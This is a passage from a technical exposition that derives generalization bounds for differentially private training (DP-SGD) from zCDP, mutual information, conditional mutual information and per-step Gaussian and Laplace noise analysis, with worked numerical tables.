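where $I_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence of the joint distribution from the independent one and $C$ depends only on $\alpha$, $\theta$ and a constant in the definition of the divergence. The limit stays finite where mutual information fails, but the added constants keep it from approaching zero even when the selection is independent of the data. It also has no rate in $n$. In a two-dimensional test with $\theta=\tfrac12$, a refined version of the bound gave 71.9 for a quantity whose true value was 0.18. When Zhang and colleagues weakened the dependence on the data, the true value fell to 0.009 and the bound only to 71.1. A result of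 this kind can rule out unlimited growth, but it cannot certify a small generalization gap.

The rates in the table assume that $I(W;S)$ stays below a constant as $n$ grows, so that the average information per example falls like $1/n$.

| Condition on the loss | Largest contribution of one example with information $I$ | Rate in $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
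| Sub-gamma | $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I}+cI$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Nonnegative, finite second moment | $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell^2]\,I}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Nonnegative, finite $p$-th moment, $1<p<2$ | $2M^{1/p}I^{(p-1)/p}$ | $n^{-(p-1)/p}$ |
| Sub-Weibull, $\theta<1$, no lower limit | grows with $(I_\alpha+C)^{1/\theta}$ | none |

DP-SGD does not automatically meet this assumption. In a single pass at a fixed noise multiplier $z$, the worst-case limit of $2/z^2$ nats per example is the same for 60,000 examples as for 60 million. A bound that uses only this limit therefore shrinks as the noise multiplier rises but not as the dataset grows.

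All of these bounds concern the average over many runs. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) prove high-probability bounds for a single run in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, under similar conditions on the loss: a bounded range, a limit on the exponential average, a finite moment or a finite variance.

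## A bound from the privacy parameters alone

Once the privacy accounting for a training run is complete, a generalization bound takes little further work. *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) first derives the privacy of the whole run from the privacy of each update, then applies a theorem that holds for every private algorithm. Neither step requires knowing the model's architecture, its number of parameters or the data distribution. For DP-SGD, the accounting works best in zCDP, because Gaussian noise satisfies it exactly and the $\rho$ values of successive steps add up.

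### From zCDP to mutual information

Bun and Steinke proved that if a procedure $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP and the examples in $S$ are independent, then the output $W=M(S)$ has

$$I(W;S)\le\rho\,n .$$

The proof starts from the chain rule, which splits the information into one term per example:

$$I(W;S)=\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}).$$

Take one term and fix the earlier examples at some values $x$. Write $R$ for the later examples, which are still random. The term is then the average, over values $y$ of $Z_i$, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of the output. In one of them $Z_i$ equals $y$, and in the other $Z_i$ is a random draw $Y'$. Both are mixtures over $R$, and because $R$ is independent of $Z_i$, both mixtures have the same weights. Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex, so the divergence between two such mixtures is at most the average divergence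 between their matching parts:

$$D\big(M(x,y,R)\,\Vert\,M(x,Y',R)\big)\le\mathbb E_{y',r}\,D\big(M(x,y,r)\,\Vert\,M(x,y',r)\big)\le\rho .$$

The last inequality holds because $(x,y,r)$ and $(x,y',r)$ differ in one example. Under $\rho$-zCDP, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between their output distributions is at most $\rho\alpha$. The Rényi divergence converges to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1, so each of the $n$ terms is at most $\rho$.

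Putting $I(W;S)\le\rho n$ into Xu and Raginsky's bound cancels the $n$:

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\rho n}=\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

The individual-sample bound gives the same value, because the convexity argument without the conditioning shows that $I(W;Z_i)\le\rho$. Pure $\varepsilon$-privacy implies $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$-zCDP, so a purely private algorithm has an expected gap of at most $\sigma\varepsilon$. For the 0–1 loss, this bound is $\varepsilon/2$.

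The bound also covers a sub-Gaussian loss chosen after inspecting the trained model, because further processing of a private output cannot reveal more about the data. It fails only if the person choosing the loss also looks at the training examples.

### Dependent examples

If the records are not independent, Bun and Steinke's limit rises from $\rho n$ to $\rho n^2$. They show that the square is necessary with a dataset made of one random record copied $n$ times. Noise that hides one record's contribution to an average does not hide $n$ identical contributions, because they shift the average $n$ times as far and so raise the divergence by a factor of $n^2$. In the running example, the limit would rise from 1,200 nats to 72 million.

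Real datasets fall between these extremes, with several photographs of the same object or several messages from the same person. Suppose the data consist of independent groups of $\ell$ near-copies. Bun and Steinke's theorem for grouped data gives a limit of $\rho\ell^2$ nats per group, and the bound on the gap becomes $\sigma\ell\sqrt{2\rho}$. With five copies of each example and $\rho=0.02$, the bound for the 0–1 loss is 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the five copies always land in different batches, their contributions add up to $\rho\ell$ nats instead of $\rho\ell^2$, and the bound is 0.22. Removing duplicates before training is therefore worth doing for the bound as well as for the model.

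### The running example

The running example has $\rho=2/z^2$, which at $z=10$ is the trial value of 0.02. For the 0–1 loss, with $\sigma=\tfrac12$, the limit on the expected gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}=\frac{2\sigma}{z}=\frac1z=0.1 .$$

It is possible to halve this. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare the run on all the data with a run that leaves one example out, instead of one that swaps it for another. They call an algorithm $\varepsilon$-ALKL stable (average leave-one-out Kullback–Leibler stable) if, for every dataset $s$,

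$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(M(s)\,\Vert\,M_i(s_{-i})\big)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the dataset without example $i$ and $M_i$ is any procedure that does without that example. They prove that $I(W;S)\le\varepsilon n$ for independent examples. The key fact is that, among all reference distributions, the mixture that defines mutual information has the smallest average divergence. Any other reference, such as the run without the example, can only give a larger value and therefore a valid upper limit.

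For DP-SGD, let $M_i$ be the same run with example $i$'s gradient set to zero. This convention lowers $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.005 in the running example. The divergence is then at most $1/(2z^2)$, and the expected gap is at most $\sigma/z=0.05$. With a training error of 3%, the second-moment bound for nonnegative losses also improves, from 0.06 to 0.023.

The table gives both limits for the 0–1 loss in a single pass. The last column gives the length of the noise vector in one averaged update of a network with a million parameters. The average clipped gradient in that update has length at most 1.

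| Noise multiplier $z$ | $\rho=2/z^2$ | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ | Gap limit, example swapped | Gap limit, example left out | Length of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11.6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 30 | 0.0022 | 0.32 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 50 |

At $z=1$ the swapped-example limit is vacuous, and a limit of 50 percentage points on the gap is hardly informative either. At $z=30$ the limits are small, but the noise vector in each update is at least fifty times as long as the signal.

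The bound grows in proportion to the square root of the number of times the data is used. Ten passes at $z=10$ give $\rho=0.2$ and a bound of 0.32, or 0.16 with the example left out. Tuning runs count as uses too. Training twenty models on the same examples with different learning rates gives $\rho=0.4$ and a bound of 0.45, or 0.22 with the example left out. This bound applies to whichever model is kept, provided the choice depends only on the models themselves or on separate validation data. Comparing exact training errors uses the training data again without noise, so the privacy accounting no longer covers the choice.

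### Making the bound shrink with more data

At a fixed $z$, these limits do not shrink with more data, because the information bound $\rho n$ grows in proportion to $n$. For them to shrink, $I(W;S)$ has to grow more slowly than $n$, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund (2020) state in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data*.

In DP-SGD, $z$ therefore has to rise with $n$, and whether this makes the updates noisier depends on the batch size. Suppose the dataset grows tenfold to 600,000 examples. If the batch size stays at 600 and the number of steps grows to 1,000, raising $z$ makes every update noisier. But if the number of steps stays at 100 and the batch size grows to 6,000, $z$ can rise from 10 to 100 without changing the noise on the averaged gradient, whose standard deviation $zK/b$ is still 1/60. The bound on the gap then falls from 0.1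 to 0.01. So if the extra data goes into larger batches, the bound can fall like $1/n$ without noisier updates.

The same scaling appears in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\alpha_t$ to the parameters at step $t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the Rényi divergence of each step, add the steps up and arrive at

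$$\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]\le\frac{\sqrt2\,LC}{n}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t\Big)^{1/2}$$

for a loss bounded by $C$ and gradients no longer than $L$, with randomly sampled batches. Their noise does not depend on the batch size, so in DP-SGD's terms $z$ grows in proportion to $b$. It is also very large. At a learning rate of 0.1, with $K=1$ and batches of 600, it corresponds to $z\approx2{,}700$. They argue that ordinary differential privacy is too strict a notion for this purpose, because a loose budget makes the bound vacuous and a tight one ruins the model.

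Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund take another way out, which is to assume that the data can take only finitely many values. If there are $m$ possible examples and the algorithm ignores their order, then only the count of each value matters. At most $(n+1)^{m-1}$ different sets of counts exist, so the information is at most $(m-1)\log(n+1)$, whatever the noise. The limit on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(m-1)\log(n+1)}{n}} .$$

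With $n=60{,}000$ and the 0–1 loss, this bound is below 0.1 only if $m$ is at most 110. A small survey table might meet this condition, but images do not. The corresponding bounds for private algorithms replace the factor $\log(n+1)$ with a smaller one that depends on the privacy level.

### What a single (ε, δ) pair leaves open

Many papers report a model's privacy only as one pair, such as $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, which is not enough to bound the mutual information.

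Consider a procedure that handles each training record independently, publishing the whole record with probability $\delta$ and a blank otherwise. Replacing one record changes the output only if the procedure publishes that record, so the procedure satisfies $(0,\delta)$-privacy. With $\delta=10^{-5}$ and 60,000 records, it publishes 0.6 records on average and at least one in 45% of runs. This is a severe privacy breach for the people whose records it publishes, but it has almost no effect on generalization. A predictor built from the output can do better on a training example than on a new one only if that example was published, so the expected gap for a 0–1 loss is at most $10^{-5}$.

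The mutual information is nonetheless infinite if the records are continuous. The output contains an exact copy of $Z_i$ with probability $\delta$, whereas an output independent of $Z_i$ would contain one with probability zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. For discrete records, the bound can be finite but still very loose. If each record consists of 784 random bytes, about the size of an MNIST image, it contributes 0.043 nats. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.15, about 15,000 times the true maximum.

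DP-SGD differs from the record-publishing procedure because its Gaussian noise limits the probability of large disclosures at every level of $\delta$ at once. But a single reported $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair does not distinguish the two. Anyone who wants a tight bound should therefore find $z$, $b$ and the number of steps in the paper and recompute $\rho$ from them.

If the pair is all there is, total variation still gives something for bounded losses. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of an outcome set on two neighbouring datasets. Privacy gives $p\le e^\varepsilon q+\delta$ and, for the complementary set with the datasets exchanged, $1-q\le e^\varepsilon(1-p)+\delta$. Adding the two and solving for $p-q$ yields

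$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{e^\varepsilon-1+2\delta}{e^\varepsilon+1},$$

and for independent examples this also limits the gap of a loss between 0 and 1. The record-publishing procedure gets its correct ceiling of $\delta$. The running example, with $\varepsilon\approx0.98$, gets 0.45. Starting from the sharper value $\varepsilon\approx0.79$ gives 0.38, which is still almost four times the limit that comes from $\rho$.

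Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, correct the information measure using the same paired examples and coin tosses as Wang and Mao's bound. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the trained model reveals about all $n$ tosses to someone who already knows all $2n$ examples. Publishing a whole record therefore reveals at most $\log 2$ nats, however complicated the record is. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$.

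An algorithm whose output distribution changes by at most $\delta$ in total variation when one record changes has CMI at most $\delta n$. For the record-publishing procedure, this limits the gap to 0.0045, which is far above $10^{-5}$ but finite and small. An algorithm that satisfies $\rho$-zCDP has CMI at most $\rho n$, and one that is $\varepsilon$-ALKL stable has CMI at most $\varepsilon n$. For DP-SGD, the plain bound on the gap is twice as large as the one from ordinary mutual information, because the difference between two losses ranges from −1 to 1.

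CMI also bounds the average squared gap by $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2)/n$. Gaps of opposite sign can't cancel in this average. In the running example, leaving out the training example gives a CMI of at most 300 nats, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.12.

### Where the theorems came from

Most of these results grew out of a problem in statistics, which is that analysts often choose their next question after seeing the answers to earlier ones on the same data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example with random data, in which $n$ records have about $n$ yes-or-no features each and labels unrelated to any of them. The analyst measures how well each feature predicts the label, then builds a classifier in which the features that beat chance vote on the label. It is 67% accurate on the sample but only 50% accurate on new data.

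Frank McSherry observed that when a purely $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithm picks a question, its expected error on that question is only about $\varepsilon$. In 2014, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this into bounds on the error of a single run, which their 2015 paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, builds on. For approximate privacy, the 2014 bounds required $\delta$ to be about $\beta^{1/\alpha}$ to answer one question with accuracy $\alpha$ and failure probability $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is about $10^{-13}$.

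Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduced the requirement to $\delta=\alpha\beta$, or 0.005 in the same case. Their proof considers about $1/\beta$ copies of the algorithm, each run on its own dataset, and a monitor that picks the most overfitted result. If one run overfitted with probability $\beta$, then at least one copy usually would, and the monitor would find it. But the monitor only processes private outputs, so it is also private and its expected generalization error must be small. This link between privacy and generalization is optimal up to constants.

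The constants still mattered in practice. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) lowered them substantially in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, with a proof that needs no monitor. After the algorithm has answered, they redraw the dataset from its distribution conditional on those answers. The new dataset and the answers have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the answers, so the answers are just as likely to be accurate on the new dataset. Accurate answers must therefore be close to the average over all such datasets, and privacy keeps that average close to the population value.

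He and colleagues work with single runs and $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy. For losses between 0 and 1 and a large enough sample, they show that the gap is below $9\varepsilon$ except with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon}\delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac2\varepsilon ,$$

where the best earlier result had $13\varepsilon$. In the running example $9\varepsilon$ is 8.8. To bring it down to 1 at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise multiplier would have to be about 87, at which point the expected gap is at most 0.011. Part of this difference is the price of a statement about single runs, and part is the loss from passing through $\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues' notion of max-information, a stricter relative of mutual information, leads to other bounds for single runs.

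### The objection that the bound does not depend on the data

If every example in the population is the same image with the same label, the gap is zero, but the bound at $z=10$ is still 0.05. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016) argue in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* that differential privacy covers the worst dataset and the worst replacement, even when neither occurs in practice, so a bound based on it can be much larger than the true gap. They propose averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over random datasets and random replacements instead. This average equals the expected gap exactly for algorithms that draw a model with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$, with or without a regularizer, when the loss is a negative log-likelihood.

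The average depends on the unknown data distribution, so one has to estimate or bound it with further measurements from training. The privacy bound, however, requires only $z$ and the number of times each example appears, so anyone can compute it before training begins. It also holds for datasets that nobody has inspected, such as records that stay on users' phones.

Errors can come close to the worst case. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) applied the same chain, from zCDP to mutual information to error, to a system that answers statistical questions with Gaussian noise. An analyst who deliberately overfit to 5,000 records produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of the resulting upper limit, even with 50,000 questions. The paper also found that such limits are often far too pessimistic for ordinary analysts.

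A small construction brings DP-SGD even closer to its limit. Each example has a random label of $+1$ or $-1$ and a single feature, drawn from so many possible features that no two examples share one. A linear classifier starts at zero and is trained with the hinge loss in a single step on all 60,000 examples, with $K=1$ and $z=10$. Each training example pushes the weight of its own feature towards its label by one unit, and the noise on that weight has a standard deviation of ten units. The classifier therefore gets a training example wrong with probability 0.460 and a new one with probability 0.5. The gap is 0.040, against a limit of 0.05. At this noise level, no bound for a single step that depends on $z$ alone can therefore go below 0.04. Over 100 steps, the gap in the same construction drops to 0.004, because noise from every step accumulates on each weight while each example still pushes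 only once.

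## A bound from the noise in each step: Gaussian and Laplace

Differential privacy limits the effect of replacing one example with another in the worst case that clipping allows, where the two gradients have length $K$ and point in opposite directions. Most pairs of gradients are closer together, and a bound can use their typical distance if it starts from the noise in each step instead of the privacy guarantee of the whole run. In *Analyzing the Generalization Capability of SGLD Using Properties of Gaussian Channels*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) derived such a bound for Gaussian noise. Wang, Gao and Calmon later extended it to Laplace and uniform noise and to all three measures of difference between distributions.

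### One step as a noisy channel

Each DP-SGD step passes the sum of the clipped gradients through an additive-noise channel, which outputs its input plus random noise. The rest of the step uses only the noisy sum and the previous parameters $W_{t-1}$, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the batch.

Take an example $Z$ that training uses at step $t$, and write $\bar g(w,Z)$ for its clipped gradient at parameters $w$. In a single pass, $W_{t-1}$ is independent of $Z$ because training has not yet touched that example. Now imagine a second copy of the step in which an independent fresh example $Z'$ takes the place of $Z$. Both copies start from the same $W_{t-1}$ and contain the same $b-1$ other examples. Probabilists call this way of pairing two random processes a coupling. The two sums of gradients then differ only by the shift

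$$v=\bar g(W_{t-1},Z)-\bar g(W_{t-1},Z').$$

Let $C(v)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noise shifted by $v$ and the same noise left in place. It is the cost of the shift. By the same convexity argument as in the zCDP proof, the information is at most the average cost:

$$I(W_t;Z)\le\mathbb E\big[C(v)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues also prove the corresponding statement for total variation and chi-squared divergence. Rescaling two distributions by the same factor does not change the divergence between them, so the learning rate and the batch size drop out, and the divergence depends only on the size of the shift relative to the noise.

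The argument requires the single pass. If an earlier step had used $Z$, the two copies would start from different parameters, and the shift would also include that difference.

Each step uses $b=n/T$ examples, so averaging over the examples becomes averaging over the steps:

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]\Big|\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[C(v_t)]}.$$

In the published theorem, every term also includes a factor accounting for the information that later noise erases. Without this factor, the bound is still valid but larger.

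### What a shift costs

The table gives the published costs of a shift $v$. The Gaussian noise has standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the Laplace noise has scale $\lambda$, and the uniform noise lies between $-h$ and $h$ in a single coordinate. The 1-norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $v$, and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is its Euclidean length.

| Noise | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Chi-squared |
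|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\lVert v\rVert_2^2/(2s^2)$ | at most $\lVert v\rVert_2/(2s)$ | $\exp(\lVert v\rVert_2^2/s^2)-1$ |
| Laplace | at most $\lVert v\rVert_1/\lambda$ | at most $\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert_1/(2\lambda)}$ | at most $\exp(\lVert v\rVert_1/\lambda)-1$ |
| Uniform | infinite | $\min(1,\lvert v\rvert/(2h))$ | infinite |

The infinite entries come from the hard cutoff of uniform noise, so this argument works for uniform noise only with total variation. The total-variation entries for Gaussian and Laplace noise come from Pinsker's inequality. For small Gaussian shifts, the exact total variation is about $0.4\lVert v\rVert_2/s$, a fifth below the entry in the table.

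The shift involves two random examples, and Wang and colleagues separate them by measuring each gradient's distance from a fixed centre. For Gaussian noise the centre $e$ is the mean gradient. For Laplace noise it is the vector $\tilde e$ of coordinate-wise medians, because the median is the point with the smallest average absolute distance to a set of numbers. Define

$$V=\mathbb E\lVert\bar g-e\rVert_2^2,\qquad M=\mathbb E\lVert\bar g-\tilde e\rVert_1 .$$

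$V$ is the gradient variance, summed over all coordinates, and $M$ is the mean absolute deviation from the median. Outliers affect them differently. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is 0 for nine examples out of ten and 1 for the tenth. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The median is 0, and the mean absolute deviation from it is only 0.1.

With the noise rescaled to DP-SGD's conventions, each step adds the following to the bound, where $\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of the loss on fresh data.

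| Condition on the loss | Gaussian noise, $s=zK$ | Laplace noise, scale $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | $2\sigma\sqrt V/(zK)$ | $2\sigma\sqrt{M/\lambda}$ |
| Between 0 and $A$ | $A\,\mathbb E\lVert\bar g-e\rVert_2/(zK)$ | $A\sqrt{M/\lambda}$ |
| Finite variance | $\mathrm{sd}(\ell)\sqrt{\mathbb E\,e^{4\lVert\bar g-e\rVert_2^2/(zK)^2}-1}$ | $\mathrm{sd}(\ell)\sqrt{\mathbb E\,e^{2\lVert\bar g-\tilde e\rVert_1/\lambda}-1}$ |

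The published versions assume noise of standard deviation 1 on the averaged gradient. For the finite-variance case, they also use the inequality $e^{x/c}-1\le(e^x-1)/c$ to simplify the formula. With $K=1$ and gradients at distance 1 from their mean, that step alone makes the bound 3.7 times larger, so it is better to keep the exponent as it is in the table.

### Three constants for the Gaussian bound

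The constant $2\sigma$ in the published Gaussian bound is larger than necessary. In the cost table, the cost of a Gaussian shift $v$ is exactly $\lVert v\rVert_2^2/(2z^2K^2)$, so the bound depends on the average squared distance between two gradients. Wang and colleagues show that this average is at most $4V$ by using $\lVert x-y\rVert^2\le2\lVert x\rVert^2+2\lVert y\rVert^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two gradients' deviations from $e$. But $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent once the parameters are fixed, so the cross term averages to zero if the deviations are measured from the mean gradient at those parameters. The average squared distance is then exactly $2V_t$, where $V_t$ is the variance around that mean, averaged over the possible values of $W_{t-1}$. The information is therefore at most $V_t/(z^2K^2)$, and since $V_t\le V$, the constant falls to $\sqrt2\sigma$.

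Changing the comparison lowers it again. Feldman and Steinke's argument allows any reference distribution that does not depend on the example. Instead of a step with a fresh example in place of $Z$, take a step with the mean gradient in its place. The shift is now the distance of one gradient from the mean, whose square averages $V_t$, and

$$I(W_t;Z)\le\frac{V_t}{2z^2K^2},\qquad \Big|\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]\Big|\le\frac{\sigma}{zK}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{V_t}.$$

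Wang and colleagues use the same centring when they analyse Langevin dynamics, but not in their proof for DP-SGD.

A clipped gradient has length at most $K$, so $V_t$ is at most $K^2$. The table gives the results of all the versions for the running example with the 0–1 loss, once with $V_t = K^2$ and once with $V_t = K^2/4$.

| Comparison | Information per example | Gap, $V_t=K^2$ | Gap, $V_t=K^2/4$ |
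|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case swap, from privacy alone | $2/z^2$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Published bound, constant $2\sigma$ | $2V/(z^2K^2)$ | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Exact average distance, $\sqrt2\sigma$ | $V_t/(z^2K^2)$ | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| Mean gradient as reference, $\sigma$ | $V_t/(2z^2K^2)$ | 0.050 | 0.025 |

In the worst case, the last row equals $\sigma/z=0.05$, the limit the previous section found by leaving the example out. Leaving it out compares its gradient with zero, so the bound depends on the average squared length of the gradients. Comparing with the mean gradient instead subtracts the squared length of that mean from the average, so the bound is never worse.

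The constant cannot be lowered much. In the example with one private feature per training point, nearly all the gradients have length $K$ and point in unrelated directions, so their variance is almost exactly $K^2$. The measured gap is 0.040, against a limit of 0.05, so no valid constant in front of $\sqrt{V_t}/(zK)$ can be below about $0.8\sigma$.

The improvement comes from datasets whose examples have similar gradients. On the earlier dataset of identical images with identical labels, $V_t$ is zero at every step, so the bound is also zero. Random labels raise the variance, because similar images with different labels pull the parameters in different directions and the mean gradient shrinks.

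The bound is still loose because the coupling gives both copies of the step the same other examples. In the real run these examples are random, which helps to hide $Z$. If the gradients are spread evenly over a million weights, this randomness is negligible next to the added noise. But if they vary in only ten directions, with a variance of 0.1 in each, the other 599 gradients add a variance of about 60 to the noise variance of 100 in those directions, and the information about $Z$ falls by more than a third.

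### Which measure is tightest now

With the smaller constant, total variation is no longer the tightest of the three measures in every run, even when little is known about the loss beyond its range. For the 0–1 loss, the Kullback–Leibler bound contributes $\sqrt{V_t}/(2zK)$ per step, and the published total-variation bound contributes $\mathbb E\lVert\bar g-e\rVert_2/(zK)$. The total-variation contribution is smaller only when the average distance from the mean is less than half the root-mean-square distance.

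Early in training, clipping shortens nearly every gradient to length $K$, so the two distances are almost the same. With a variance near $K^2$, the Kullback–Leibler limit is 0.05 and the total variation limit is 0.1. Later, once the model classifies most examples with confidence, most gradients are near zero. If 4% of the gradients still have length $K$, in unrelated directions, the variance is $0.04K^2$ and the average distance is about $0.04K$. The Kullback–Leibler limit is then 0.01 and the total variation limit is 0.004. Both limits hold for each example separately, so one can compute both at every step and keep the smaller.

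### Estimating the variance from the batch

The variance depends on the unknown data distribution, but a single pass makes it easy to estimate. Since $W_{t-1}$ is independent of the current batch, the batch is a fresh random sample for measuring the gradients at $W_{t-1}$. Wang and colleagues suggest using the variance within the batch, or a held-out set if the batches are small. The unbiased estimate is

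$$\hat V_t=\frac{b}{b-1}\bigg(\frac1b\sum_{i\in\mathcal B_t}\lVert\bar g_i\rVert_2^2-\Big\lVert\frac1b\sum_{i\in\mathcal B_t}\bar g_i\Big\rVert_2^2\bigg).$$

DP-SGD already computes every clipped gradient and their sum, so the variance estimate only requires adding a running total of squared lengths. If all 600 clipped gradients in a batch have length 1 and their average has length 0.6, the estimate is about 0.64, and the step contributes $0.5\cdot0.8/10=0.04$ to the bound. With a batch of 600, the standard error of one such estimate is at most about $0.04K^2$. Averaging the estimates over all steps before taking the square root gives a slightly larger bound, but avoids the downward bias of taking the root of each noisy estimate.

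This formula must use the clipped gradients, since the noise only has to hide those. The within-batch variance matches $V_t$, the variance around the mean at the current parameters. The published $V$ also includes differences in the mean gradient between training runs, which cannot be measured from a single batch.

In their experiments on Langevin dynamics, where the batches recur, Wang and colleagues instead trained each network four times, recorded the batch gradient at each iteration and took the population variance of the four gradients. This divides by four instead of three, which makes the variance estimate a quarter too small on average and the resulting bound about 13% too small.

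Publishing the estimate causes additional privacy loss. It uses the training gradients without noise, so the model's privacy guarantee does not cover it, and it needs its own noise before release. The bound holds whether or not the estimate is published.

Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, is a natural use for such estimates. A phone rarely has enough examples for a held-out set, so Wang and colleagues propose that it compute a bound on its generalization gap and add it to its training loss, entirely on the device. Suppose a phone trains once through its examples in batches of 10, with $K=1$ and noise of standard deviation 1 on the averaged gradient, so $z=10$. For a 0–1 loss, the total-variation bound on its gap is at most 0.1, whether it holds 50 examples or 5,000.

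### Batch size and the gradient variance

A large gradient variance does not always mean a large gap. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Wang and Mao's 2022 bound for ordinary SGD, which also depends on gradient variance. Because ordinary SGD adds no noise, Wang and Mao analysed a randomly perturbed copy of the training run and added a penalty for the difference in loss between the copy and the original. On an 18-layer image classifier, the measured gap shrank as the batches got smaller, but the bound grew. Peng and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variance term, while the penalty term followed the measured gap to some extent.

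The same mismatch can arise in DP-SGD. Halving the batch to 300 while keeping the noise on the averaged gradient at a standard deviation of $1/60$ lowers the noise multiplier $z$ from 10 to 5. This doubles the worst-case bound from 0.05 to 0.1, regardless of how the true gap changes. The bound is therefore a poor guide for choosing the batch size.

Wang and colleagues interpret the gradient variance as a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. Peng and colleagues note that this requires further conditions, such as a training loss near zero, which DP-SGD's noise usually prevents. Their own bound uses curvature directly and is small when the loss is flat along the weights that vary most between training runs.

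### Laplace noise: a linear cost that should be quadratic

The published Laplace term grows in proportion to the shift, while the Gaussian term grows with its square, so the two bounds depend differently on the batch size $b$. If the noise on the averaged gradient has a fixed scale of 1, the noise on the sum has scale $b$, and the table of bounds gives $2\sigma\sqrt V/b$ for Gaussian noise and $2\sigma\sqrt{M/b}$ for Laplace noise. Raising the batch size from 600 to 6,000 then divides the Gaussian bound by 10 but the Laplace bound by only about 3.2.

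The difference comes from an approximation. For one coordinate with shift $v$, write $u=\lvert v\rvert/\lambda$. Wang and colleagues first compute the exact divergence,

$$u+e^{-u}-1,$$

and then drop $e^{-u}-1$, which is negative. What remains is the linear cost $u$. But for small $u$ the dropped terms cancel almost all of it, and the exact cost is close to $u^2/2$. *Renyi Differential Privacy* lists the same expansion for the Laplace mechanism at order 1. Since $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2/2$ for every $u\ge0$, the quadratic expression is also an upper limit, and summing over the coordinates gives

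$$C(v)\le\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

This has the same form as the Gaussian term, with $\lambda$ in place of $s$. The mean-gradient comparison works for any noise, so the gap is at most the average over steps of $\sigma\sqrt{V_t}/\lambda$. With $\lambda=b$, the bound falls like $1/b$, and the weaker dependence on the batch size disappears.

In a network with many weights, the correction is very large. Suppose the running example uses Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation of 10 per coordinate. A Laplace variable has standard deviation $\sqrt2\lambda$, so $\lambda=7.07$. Suppose also that two clipped gradients of a network with a million weights differ by 0.0014 in every coordinate, so the distance between them is about $\sqrt2$. The linear bound on the KL divergence is then 200 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.02 nats. For the 0–1 loss,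 200 nats limits the gap to 10, and 0.02 nats limits it to 0.1.

For small shifts, Laplace noise is still worse than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation $s$. A shift of $v$ gives a KL divergence of at most $\lVert v\rVert_2^2/s^2$, twice the Gaussian value, because the sharp peak of the Laplace density makes small shifts easier to detect. This raises the worst-case bound in the running example from 0.05 to 0.071. Laplace noise gives a smaller divergence than Gaussian noise only when a single coordinate shifts by more than about $1.8s$. Clipped gradients differ by at most $2K$, so in DP-SGD this requires a noise multiplier below about 1.1 and gradients concentrated on very few weights.

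The corrected bound also avoids computing medians, which would require keeping all 600 gradients of a batch in memory, because $\hat V_t$ needs only sums.

### The dimension cost of 1-norm clipping

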